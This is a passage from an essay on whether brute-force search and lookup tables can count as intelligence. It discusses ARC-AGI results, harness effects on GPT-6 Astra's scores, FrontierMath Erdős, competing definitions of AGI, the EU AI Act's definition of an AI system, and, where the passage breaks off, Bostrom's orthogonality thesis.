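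Later models needed far less test-time compute. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 84.7% for 17 cents a puzzle, nearly matching o3's higher score at about 1/27,000 of the price. Price is only a rough guide to computation, but a difference this large means heavy sampling is no longer necessary. Some of the computation may have moved into training, just as AlphaZero's hours of training let it search less during a match.

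### Puzzles designed against brute force

Chollet and his colleagues did not regard the 2020 results as a success for AI. They thought nearly half of the private puzzles might be solvable by exhaustive search, so a high score could reflect computing power instead of reasoning. One of their stated aims for a second version, ARC-AGI-2, was to make it "less brute-forcible".

They did this mainly by combining rules. In one puzzle, the test-taker has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each object into the hole of the same shape. Other puzzles require several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. A program for such a puzzle is longer, and each added step multiplies the number of possible programs to try. Still, at least two people with no special training solved each puzzle, and about 75% of human attempts succeeded.

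Icecuber's program scored 17% on one set of the old puzzles but only 1.6% on the new ones. This doesn't prove that the new puzzles were especially hard for brute force, because a released version of o3 also fell, from 53% to 3%. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as little better than noise. Later results show a clearer difference between the methods. At the end of 2025, the best competition entry reached 24% for 20 cents a puzzle, while the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 37.6% for $2.20. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

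The third version replaces puzzles with small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on it, describes games played on a 64 × 64 grid with a handful of controls and no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Apart from some easy opening levels, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries. At those odds, the chance of solving five levels in a row would be at most one in 10^20.

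They also score the number of actions. If a typical successful human finishes a level in 10 actions and a machine takes 20, the machine gets (10/20)^2 = 25% for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. The paper lists penalizing brute force as an advantage of this rule, since a system that blindly tries many options will take many actions.

The rule penalises a machine for trying things out in the game but not for computation between actions, which isn't counted. A system could work through a billion possible plans, carry out the best one and score full marks. But it would need to predict what each action leads to, and it isn't given the rules, so it has to learn them from a small number of moves. Brute-force planning is therefore useless to a machine that doesn't understand the game well enough to predict it.

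When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

### One model, two harnesses

That software is called a harness. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for every company's models, and with it Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condense the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each setting for how much the model reasons. Four of those settings appear here.

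| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Astra's better scores mostly took less computation, which we would not expect if it were winning by brute force. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and took less than a third of the time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning switched off in one harness than at maximum effort in the other.

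The most likely explanation is memory. A person who had to solve a puzzle while remembering only her own brief notes would keep working out the same things, and she would sometimes fail because her notes left out something important. OpenAI had already argued this about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). As The Decoder explains, the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and Sol scored only 7.8%. ARC Prize defended a common setup as the fairest way to compare companies, and it now reports both kinds of score.

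The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models in the same harness, while the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do when it keeps track of its own thinking. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% as if both came from the same test. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Some of a system's score can also come from the intelligence of the people who wrote its harness. Before the release, researchers wrote harnesses with a few of the public games in mind. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter seems different, because it keeps and condenses past reasoning, which is useful for almost any long task.

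Astra's low action count is the strongest evidence that it was not blindly trying things. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In the Standard harness, it kept notes on objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote search programs for individual games, including one that found paths through a maze. An intelligent player can choose to use a search program as a tool, as a person might use a calculator.

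Astra cost more per game than people did, however. The cheapest of the runs above cost about $315 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra would therefore rank above a typical player if intelligence were measured by how little experience it needs with a new task, but not if it were measured by how little money it needs.

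### Problems that nobody had solved

In ARC the answers already exist, even if the designers keep them secret. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tried a harder test with a much better verifier. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave models 68 conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised and that mathematicians had not settled by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for interest and difficulty. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

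With such a verifier, a machine could in principle solve every provable conjecture in the set by brute force. It could list every string of symbols in order of length and have Lean check each one until a proof is found. But 100 symbols can form 10^2000 different strings of just 1,000 characters, and real proofs can be far longer. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

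Five models each got one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four models settled none. Astra's attempts had run beyond $300 because OpenAI had not yet published its prices. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards and left out a third solution, which had cost $405. That solution disproved a 1931 conjecture about sets of numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8.

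Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra reportedly settled five of the conjectures, for a total of over $220,000. The pattern of successes matters more than the total:

| Conjectures | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Two that Astra settled every time | 10 | 10 |
| Three that it settled in some attempts | 10 | 4 |
| 56 others that it tried two to five times each | 172 | 0 |

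Astra could reliably settle two conjectures and sometimes settle three more, but it could not settle the others at these budgets. If every attempt on every conjecture had the same chance, the successes would have been scattered across the list. According to a first look by Adamczewski and Bloom, Astra's six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, so it was not just repeating a single lucky find.

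The 172 failures don't prove that more tries would be pointless. If each try had a 1% chance of success, there would be about an 18% chance of all 172 failing. But with a 1% chance per try, the 500 tries in the earlier example would cost up to $150,000 for one conjecture, at $300 each.

These results no longer show which conjectures remain open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The September figures remain useful because Epoch AI fixed the problems and budget beforehand and reported the failures, whereas we can't tell how often a company tried if it announces only its successes.

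### Are language models lookup tables?

A model can't have looked up the proof of a conjecture that nobody had proved, so a plain store of past answers would have scored zero. The model may still have combined known techniques, as mathematicians usually do, and Adamczewski and Bloom are careful not to claim that the solutions contain important new ideas.

No machine could store a complete table of answers, even for ARC puzzles. A grid can have 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell can be one of ten colours, which allows 10^900 different grids of that size alone. Shieber's argument about conversation therefore applies here too. A more serious suggestion is that a language model stores a great many answers and methods and adapts the closest one to the question.

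In 2024, ARC Prize described older language models as holding millions of small programs picked up from human writing, and fetching one to apply when given a question. It said such a system could be very skilled at familiar tasks but could not combine those programs in a new way. Commenting on o1, ARC Prize thought the new models had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning. After o3, it accepted that a model could recombine what it knew while working on a problem.

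We can test whether a model is relying on stored answers by changing the questions. In 2024, a team at Apple led by Iman Mirzadeh took arithmetic problems for schoolchildren and varied the names and numbers. Models generally did worse when the numbers changed, although the method of solution was the same. They did much worse when the team added an irrelevant remark. In a problem about counting kiwis, some models subtracted the five that were smaller than average. The models did better than a lookup table, which would have failed on every altered problem, but worse than someone who fully understood the arithmetic would have done. Today's models do far harder mathematics than those did, so the experiment is more useful as a way to look for memorisation than as a measure of how much remains.

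Newer models show subtler signs of having trained on benchmark material. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the coloured grids as numbers, without naming the test or saying which number stood for which colour. Gemini's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour scheme. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as strong evidence that the training data included a lot of ARC material.

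The paper suggests an explanation that doesn't require Gemini to have stored the private answers. Developers could have a model invent puzzles similar to the public ones, solve them, keep the solutions that pass a check and train on the reasoning. After millions of rounds, a "new" puzzle may be very close to one the model has practised. If this happened, the scores on the first two versions of ARC overstate how well models handle novel problems. Developers could have done it deliberately or unintentionally, and outsiders can't easily find out.

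The foundation therefore made the private games of the third version unlike the public ones. To show why public scores are worthless, it released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying people's recorded moves. The program really is a lookup table, so it has nothing to replay in a game that nobody has recorded. Astra's results come from non-public games, so such a table can't explain them, though practice on similar games might have helped.

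The same paper sharply contrasts machines, whose reasoning depends on how much they know about a subject, with people, whose reasoning does not. This seems too strong, because human reasoning also depends on stored knowledge. Chess masters rely on patterns they have learned, and a mathematician who is brilliant at geometry may be slow at genetics. It is more useful to ask how far a reasoner can go beyond what it has practised, and the models of late 2026 go much further than those of 2024.

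### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers kept trying to program what people know about chess, Go, speech and vision into their systems. This helped for a while, but larger-scale search and learning eventually did better.

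The ARC puzzles seem to support Sutton's lesson. Hand-written functions like Icecuber's performed best for years, but general-purpose models have since far outperformed them. However, Sutton recommended learning as well as search, and learning lets a system skip most candidates, so his lesson is not an argument for blind search.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in the same year that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, which now went into designing the networks and preparing their training data. He also objected to the cost of using ever more computation.

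Results from the ARC competitions support part of this reply. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best ARC scores stayed around 34%. In the 2024 competition, one group of entrants could spend about $10 on computing and another up to $10,000, yet the best score in each group was close to 55%. After o3's success, ARC Prize concluded that "further progress is about new ideas".

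Sutton could reply that the new idea, letting a model reason for longer before it answers, was itself a general way of using more computation rather than a set of facts about coloured grids. The two sides are compatible here, since people had to invent a method before extra computation could help, and the method that worked could use a great deal of it.

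## Should AI research aim at intelligence or at results?

Sutton and Brooks disagreed about how to build capable machines, not about what those machines are for. One researcher might want to create something intelligent, while another might want a machine that proves theorems and plans deliveries, whether or not it is intelligent. If brute force can never be intelligent, these aims are different, because a brute-force machine could plan the deliveries perfectly without being intelligent.

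### The aim stated at Dartmouth

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, regard the name as mainly branding, which helped attract money and distance the workshop from Norbert Wiener's rival programme, cybernetics.

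"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) set the aim of making a machine behave in ways that "would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". This aim is behavioural, and its standard comes from how we judge people. Deep Blue met it in 1997 by beating Kasparov, since we would certainly call a person who did that intelligent. A pocket calculator meets it too, because a person who could multiply twelve-digit numbers instantly would amaze us. But we would be impressed partly because of what the feat suggests about the rest of the person's mind, and a calculator has no such mind.

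The proposal also notes that a machine can solve a problem by brute force, trying all possible answers in order, if it can test whether an answer is valid. It calls this method inefficient but adds that "to exclude it one must have some criterion for efficiency of calculation", and it includes finding such a criterion among its research topics. It also conjectures that creative thinking differs from competent but unimaginative thinking by including some randomness, and that intuition must guide this randomness for it to be efficient.

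The founders of AI research stated an aim about behaviour that brute force could satisfy, but they also proposed research on efficiency, which was meant to exclude it. Within a year, Shannon and McCarthy raised the same problem for Turing's test, noting that a machine could pass by looking up its replies in a dictionary of responses. Researchers who consider only behaviour can claim success whenever a machine does a clever person's job, while those who take efficiency seriously must also ask how the machine did it.

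### Definitions of AGI and their treatment of method

Many companies and researchers now say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Their definitions vary, and three influential ones place little or no restriction on brute force.

OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A brute-force system could meet this definition if it did the work well enough. In practice it would struggle, because it needs a way to recognise a good answer. A machine can try millions of delivery routes and measure each one, but no program can reliably tell which letter to a bereaved family is best, and a machine can't test a million ways of running a hospital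 on real patients. Because the definition covers so many kinds of work, brute force is an unlikely route to AGI, although OpenAI didn't rule it out.

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI". One of them was Shane Legg, who had earlier defined universal intelligence with Hutter. Their first principle is to focus on capabilities, not processes, so a system doesn't have to think or understand as people do. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, a "virtuoso" performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rate narrow systems separately from general ones, and class Deep Blue as a narrow virtuoso and Stockfish as a narrow superhuman system.

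On this scale, a brute-force machine could in principle reach the highest level of AGI. A fixed lookup table probably could not, because Morris and colleagues expect a general system to be able to learn new skills. But they don't consistently follow their principle of judging systems by capability alone. They put calculator software at the lowest level, "No AI", even though it beats everyone at arithmetic and by that principle belongs beside Stockfish. They may have excluded it because its method is simple or because people no longer think of arithmetic as AI, but neither reason concerns what a calculator can do.

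Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took their standard from psychology instead. In "A Definition of AGI" (2025), they define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

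A lookup table could do well on general knowledge, which counts in its favour on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure but against it on Chollet's. It would fail at storing new memories if nobody could add to it. An exhaustive search could earn marks for mathematics but would lose some for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that can't remember last week's conversation might reread the transcript every time. If they refused to give credit for this, they would be judging the method as well as the result.

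A single score also depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose one system has full marks on nine of ten abilities but can't store new memories, while another scores 85% on all ten. With equal weights, the first system scores higher, 90% to 85%. If storing memories counts double, the first system's score falls to 9/11, or about 82%, and the second system scores higher.

### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

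In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's description of the article for the university, they considered three increasingly demanding levels of evidence instead of relying on one test: ordinary literacy and conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary discoveries. They think the best models have reached the expert level, and that requiring revolutionary discoveries would be unfair because very few people make any.

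They also consider it unfair to ask about a machine's inner workings when we don't ask about people's. According to a passage in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, their view is that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. They concede that general intelligence has no exact threshold, but treat people as clearly having it and pocket calculators as clearly lacking it.

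Chen and his co-authors use "intelligence" to mean the skill a mind has, while Chollet uses it to mean how readily a mind acquires new skills. Critics object that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of data. Chen's group replies that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level plays just as well as one who needed only a year. The two are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge and practised equally hard each year.

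They also differ from OpenAI, whose charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous. They argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. On their account, such a machine could have general intelligence without being AGI under OpenAI's charter. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) complains that they switch from general intelligence to "AGI" as if these were the same.

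### Objections about method

In the comments on the *Daily Nous* article, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the lookup table against Chen's group, much as Block used it against the behavioural definition. He also rejects the charge of bias, arguing that we are right to treat a person's answers differently from a machine's because we know the person produced them in roughly the way we produce ours. He compares this to recognising fruit in a shop. A glance is normally enough, but a shopper who knows someone has been making convincing imitations ought to look more closely.

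Looking more closely is good advice, but we can't tell from the table what we would find. Maudlin takes language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Shieber's calculation shows that they can't be using a complete table.

Others think we already know enough about the method. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text sufficiently explains their behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that this mechanism can't fully account for what the system does. It is hard to see how any machine could meet that demand, since everything a machine does has some mechanism behind it. The same is presumably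 true of brains, so by this standard a complete neuroscience would seem to show that people aren't intelligent either. Turing's remark about our reluctance to see intelligence in what we can explain applies here. The mechanism is also only partly known. Bergen says researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the claim that AGI has arrived comes from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system. But functionalists needn't accept that behaviour is enough for intelligence. They can say that an intelligent mind needs many internal states that affect one another, such as beliefs that guide plans, and that a table of replies has no such states.

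Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer reply to Chen's group, that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and the birds could do this even with pictures they had never seen. Nobody concludes from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. The paper also describes an experiment in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdicts, but people became less confident when the evidence was scarce or conflicting, while the models stayed confident.

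This difference in confidence is a good reason to trust the models less than the people. It is also a difference in behaviour, which the researchers saw because they recorded more than the final verdict. So the experiment is better evidence for testing behaviour more thoroughly than for abandoning it as a standard. The three authors also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original meaning of AGI, but that definition ignores process.

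Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case against narrow tests. Developers can train a model for a particular test, and good results are then weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount proofs of some of Erdős's conjectures, citing the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these came mainly from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. This is an objection to the method, but human mathematicians often recombine existing techniques too. The paper was written months before GPT-6 Astra appeared, so its account of what models can't yet do may need revising even if its argument about evidence still holds.

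### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

The dispute intensified when OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September 2026. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered it AGI. He was more cautious at the press conference. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he expected people in a couple of years to date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model". Business Standard points out that OpenAI didn't formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI.

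Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious and announced that AGI had arrived. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), Gary Marcus objected that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and judged that Astra met only one or two points. Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" that might have begun with Astra, the model before it or the one after.

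The charter sets a more definite standard. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. It scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step work. These figures show that Astra works more autonomously than earlier models. But they don't compare it with the people who do such jobs, so we can't tell from them whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

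Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't answer that question either. ARC Prize said the result was not proof of AGI, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the open-ended world in which people work. Neither side has to prove anything about brute force. Anyone who accepts the charter's definition should ask for more evidence of useful work, while those who accept Chen's may have been satisfied before Astra existed.

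### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that intelligence has a huge number of dimensions, because there are so many possible goals and environments, and that nobody can combine these dimensions into a single figure without arbitrary choices. The two systems and their memory scores are a small example of this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore think the question of whether AGI has arrived rests on a common but mistaken picture of a single scale, which runs from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence that exceeds people at practically everything.

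One definition of intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. A system is more general if it can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments, but no sharp line separates general systems from narrow ones. People are narrow in some ways too. We can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we would quickly fail at almost everything in the deep sea.

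Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" to us and AI "strange". A system is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also works as we do. Deep Blue played strong chess, which was outwardly fairly familiar, but it searched in a way no human player could. Many complaints about brute force fit this description rather well, because they arise when people discover that a machine with familiar results works in a strange way. That alone is no reason to call the machine unintelligent, just as Block's Martians could be intelligent despite their different minds. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't explain when a process is too simple to count as intelligent, so they don't answer Block's argument about the table.

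Chilson and Schwitzgebel also compare AI's ridiculous mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without proving them stupid. An image classifier might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, which no person would do, but this doesn't prove that it understands nothing. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the abilities that usually accompany such a score in people. They therefore propose abandoning the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

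### A goal for the whole field?

In 2025 Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues proposed that researchers stop treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of their field. They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who mean different things by it appear to be pursuing the same aim. They also describe a "goal lottery", in which a goal wins support through money, hype and circumstance instead of its merits. They think a goal as broad as AGI lets people postpone difficult decisions about what a system should do and for whom. They recommend that a wider group of people choose the field's goals, and that those goals be more specific and more varied.

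When researchers have a specific goal, it is often easy to decide whether to use brute force. A team that wants to find a material for better batteries can test every candidate if there are few enough and the tests are cheap, without having to decide whether the search was intelligent. Many researchers may already work this way, since only 16.2% of the respondents in Højer's survey gave intelligent technology as their research goal.

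Sutton's lesson and the ARC results offer some support for the broader aim, since they suggest that work on a general capacity can succeed where specific work has stalled. That is a good reason for some researchers to study generality, but the entire field doesn't have to pursue it or agree on when someone has achieved it. Specific products also don't satisfy the scientific aim of understanding intelligence. Someone with that aim will learn more from a machine that needs few examples than from one that gets the same score with a huge amount of computing power.

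### How researchers and policy documents define AI

Lawmakers also have to define AI, and their definition determines which systems the rules cover. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) compared researchers' definitions with those in policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations. They used Russell and Norvig's distinctions between thinking and acting, and between a human standard and a rational one.

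In the first survey, 98 AI researchers judged which of six technologies were based on AI. 93% said that Apple's voice assistant Siri was, and 80% said the same of automated licence-plate readers. No one chose binoculars. They were divided on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% said was based on AI. Researchers thus agreed fairly well about examples even though they define AI in different ways.

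Only 18 respondents wrote their own definition, and 13 of them (72%) used a rational standard. The two researchers who classified the answers initially agreed on only 56% of them. The second survey is better evidence. In it, Krafft and colleagues asked 86 AI researchers to choose among ready-made definitions, and 65% preferred one with a rational standard.

The policy documents, by contrast, tended to define AI by comparing it with humans. Of the 40 that Krafft and colleagues examined, 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it. Among the definitions they did find, 57% emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour, and 62% used the word "human", compared with 28% of the researchers' definitions. Krafft and colleagues worry that defining AI by comparison with humans draws attention to imagined humanlike machines and away from systems already in use, such as a licence-plate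 reader that influences whom the police stop.

Whether brute force counts as intelligence depends on more than the choice between a human and a rational standard. A program that plays a game perfectly by exhaustive search meets a rational standard for behaviour. It may also meet a human standard for behaviour, since Krafft and colleagues note that a machine could use hard-wired rules to do what a person does. It fails only if the definition requires it to think as people do. An official who defines AI by comparison with humans therefore has to specify whether the comparison is with what people achieve or how they achieve it.

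### A chess program in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its method. The system must be able to infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission published guidelines on this definition in February 2025. *EU AI Act unpacked #23*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the Commission had approved the guidelines but that they were technically still a draft. The final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), is dated 29 July 2025.

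In a section on systems outside the definition, the Commission discusses "classical heuristics", which apply predefined rules instead of learning from data. Its example is a chess program that uses minimax with heuristic evaluation functions. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025), which discusses the February text, lists such programs as excluded. The final text keeps the example. The Commission is more tentative than Privacy World, writing that such systems "may" fall outside the definition because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

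Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system. It cites early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply rules that doctors helped to write, as a prominent example of AI, but later mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems". A developer who has written a search program could find support for calling it AI or for saying it isn't. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) complained about the February version, and these passages still give the council reason to complain.

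The guidelines would probably lead to the following results for some familiar machines.

| Program | Is it an AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Table of stored moves | Probably not | It retrieves entries, as a database does |
| Exhaustive search at noughts and crosses | Probably not | It carries out rules that people wrote |
| Deep Blue | Uncertain | It resembles the minimax example, but search is also on the list of AI techniques |
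| AlphaZero | Yes | It learned to judge positions from its own games |
| Language model | Yes | It learned from text |

AlphaZero qualifies even if it no longer learns during a match, because the Act, unlike Wang, doesn't require a system to adapt once it is in use. The Commission also includes tests that have little to do with learning. It excludes machine-learning systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, such as a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. For programs that speed up established optimisation methods, it suggests that many years of use may indicate only "basic data processing". This comes close to writing the AI effect into law, since a technique could stop counting as AI partly because it has become familiar.

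Whether the chess program counts as AI matters little legally, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. But developers can use the same methods for more serious purposes. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

### What a definition by method leaves out

Suppose two councils use software to decide who gets a place in sheltered housing. One uses a program that learned from past decisions, and the other uses one that searches through rules its staff wrote. Both programs reject the same people. If the law applies only to the program that learned, an applicant's protection depends on a difference that she can't see and that doesn't change her result. The second council might also have chosen its program to avoid the law.

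Ignoring method creates the opposite problem, a definition that covers too much. In 2017 New York City set up a task force on automated decision systems, and a city agency complained that its definition was broad enough to include spreadsheet formulas (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). The task force spent much of its eighteen months trying to define what it was supposed to oversee. Policy on AI doesn't seem to require that "AI" refer to a unified class of technologies, though Luccioni and LaCroix conclude from such troubles that it must fail otherwise. Bicycles, lorries and trams work in different ways, but a city can make sensible traffic rules for all of them by considering where they go and whom they might hit.

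The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that Congress has never passed, takes this approach. Aspen Digital notes in a guide to legal definitions that the bill defines an automated decision system by the impact of its decisions, not its technical capability. Such a definition could cover a spreadsheet formula, but only if it decides something important, such as who gets housing. Such a formula can do real harm, so it may well deserve some scrutiny.

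Regulators would still need to ask how a system works when they inspect it. If it relies on stored answers, they should test it on cases whose answers aren't stored. If it learned from past decisions, they should check whether those decisions were fair. Knowing the method helps them predict where a system will go wrong, even if the method shouldn't determine whether the law applies.

Researchers can likewise state the result they want separately from the resources a system may use. The ARC competitions do this by limiting how much entrants can spend on computing. Entrants may use brute force within that limit, and the organisers can lower it to encourage more economical methods.

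## Must an intelligent machine have sensible goals?

Researchers who tell a machine what result they want are giving it a goal, and they may choose a bad one. Suppose a machine runs a factory superbly but makes only paperclips, long after everybody has enough. Laypeople closely associate intelligence with wisdom, so many might say that a truly intelligent machine would recognize how pointless this is. Others use "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal, whatever it is. They can call the machine brilliant even though its goal is pointless.

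A layperson could expect an intelligent machine to have sensible goals because she treats them as part of what "intelligent" means, or because she believes that a machine that gets better at reaching its goals will also develop better goals.

### What people infer from skill

Myers and Everett (2026) tested the second possibility in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, as part of nine preregistered studies with 3,895 mainly British participants. In one study, 362 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. The instructions defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI had. A breakthrough then raised this ability from very low to superhuman, and participants gave ratings from 1 to 7 before and after it.

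| Estimated change in rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, justifying actions) | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair) | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Dangerousness | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The rise in moral competence is reasonable, since a better planner may well be better at predicting whom its plans will hurt. But the definition gives no reason to expect it to care more about hurting them. Participants may have gone back to using the word in its usual sense, or they may have believed that skill leads to good motives. Another 365 people, asked directly what the breakthrough would change, also expected moral motivation to increase. But they expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they didn't assume that a more intelligent machine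 would be safe.

People's belief that an intelligent machine would have sensible goals fits current systems to some extent. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI models tend to agree more with people's moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If they are right, people could be badly mistaken about the goals of a capable model without such training.

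### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that intelligence guarantees good goals. His argument, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, sets out briefly, depends on a distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. It has three steps:

1. "Intelligence" means roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, that is, skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.
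2. An agent can search intelligently for the best plan in the service of any goal.
3. Therefore more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

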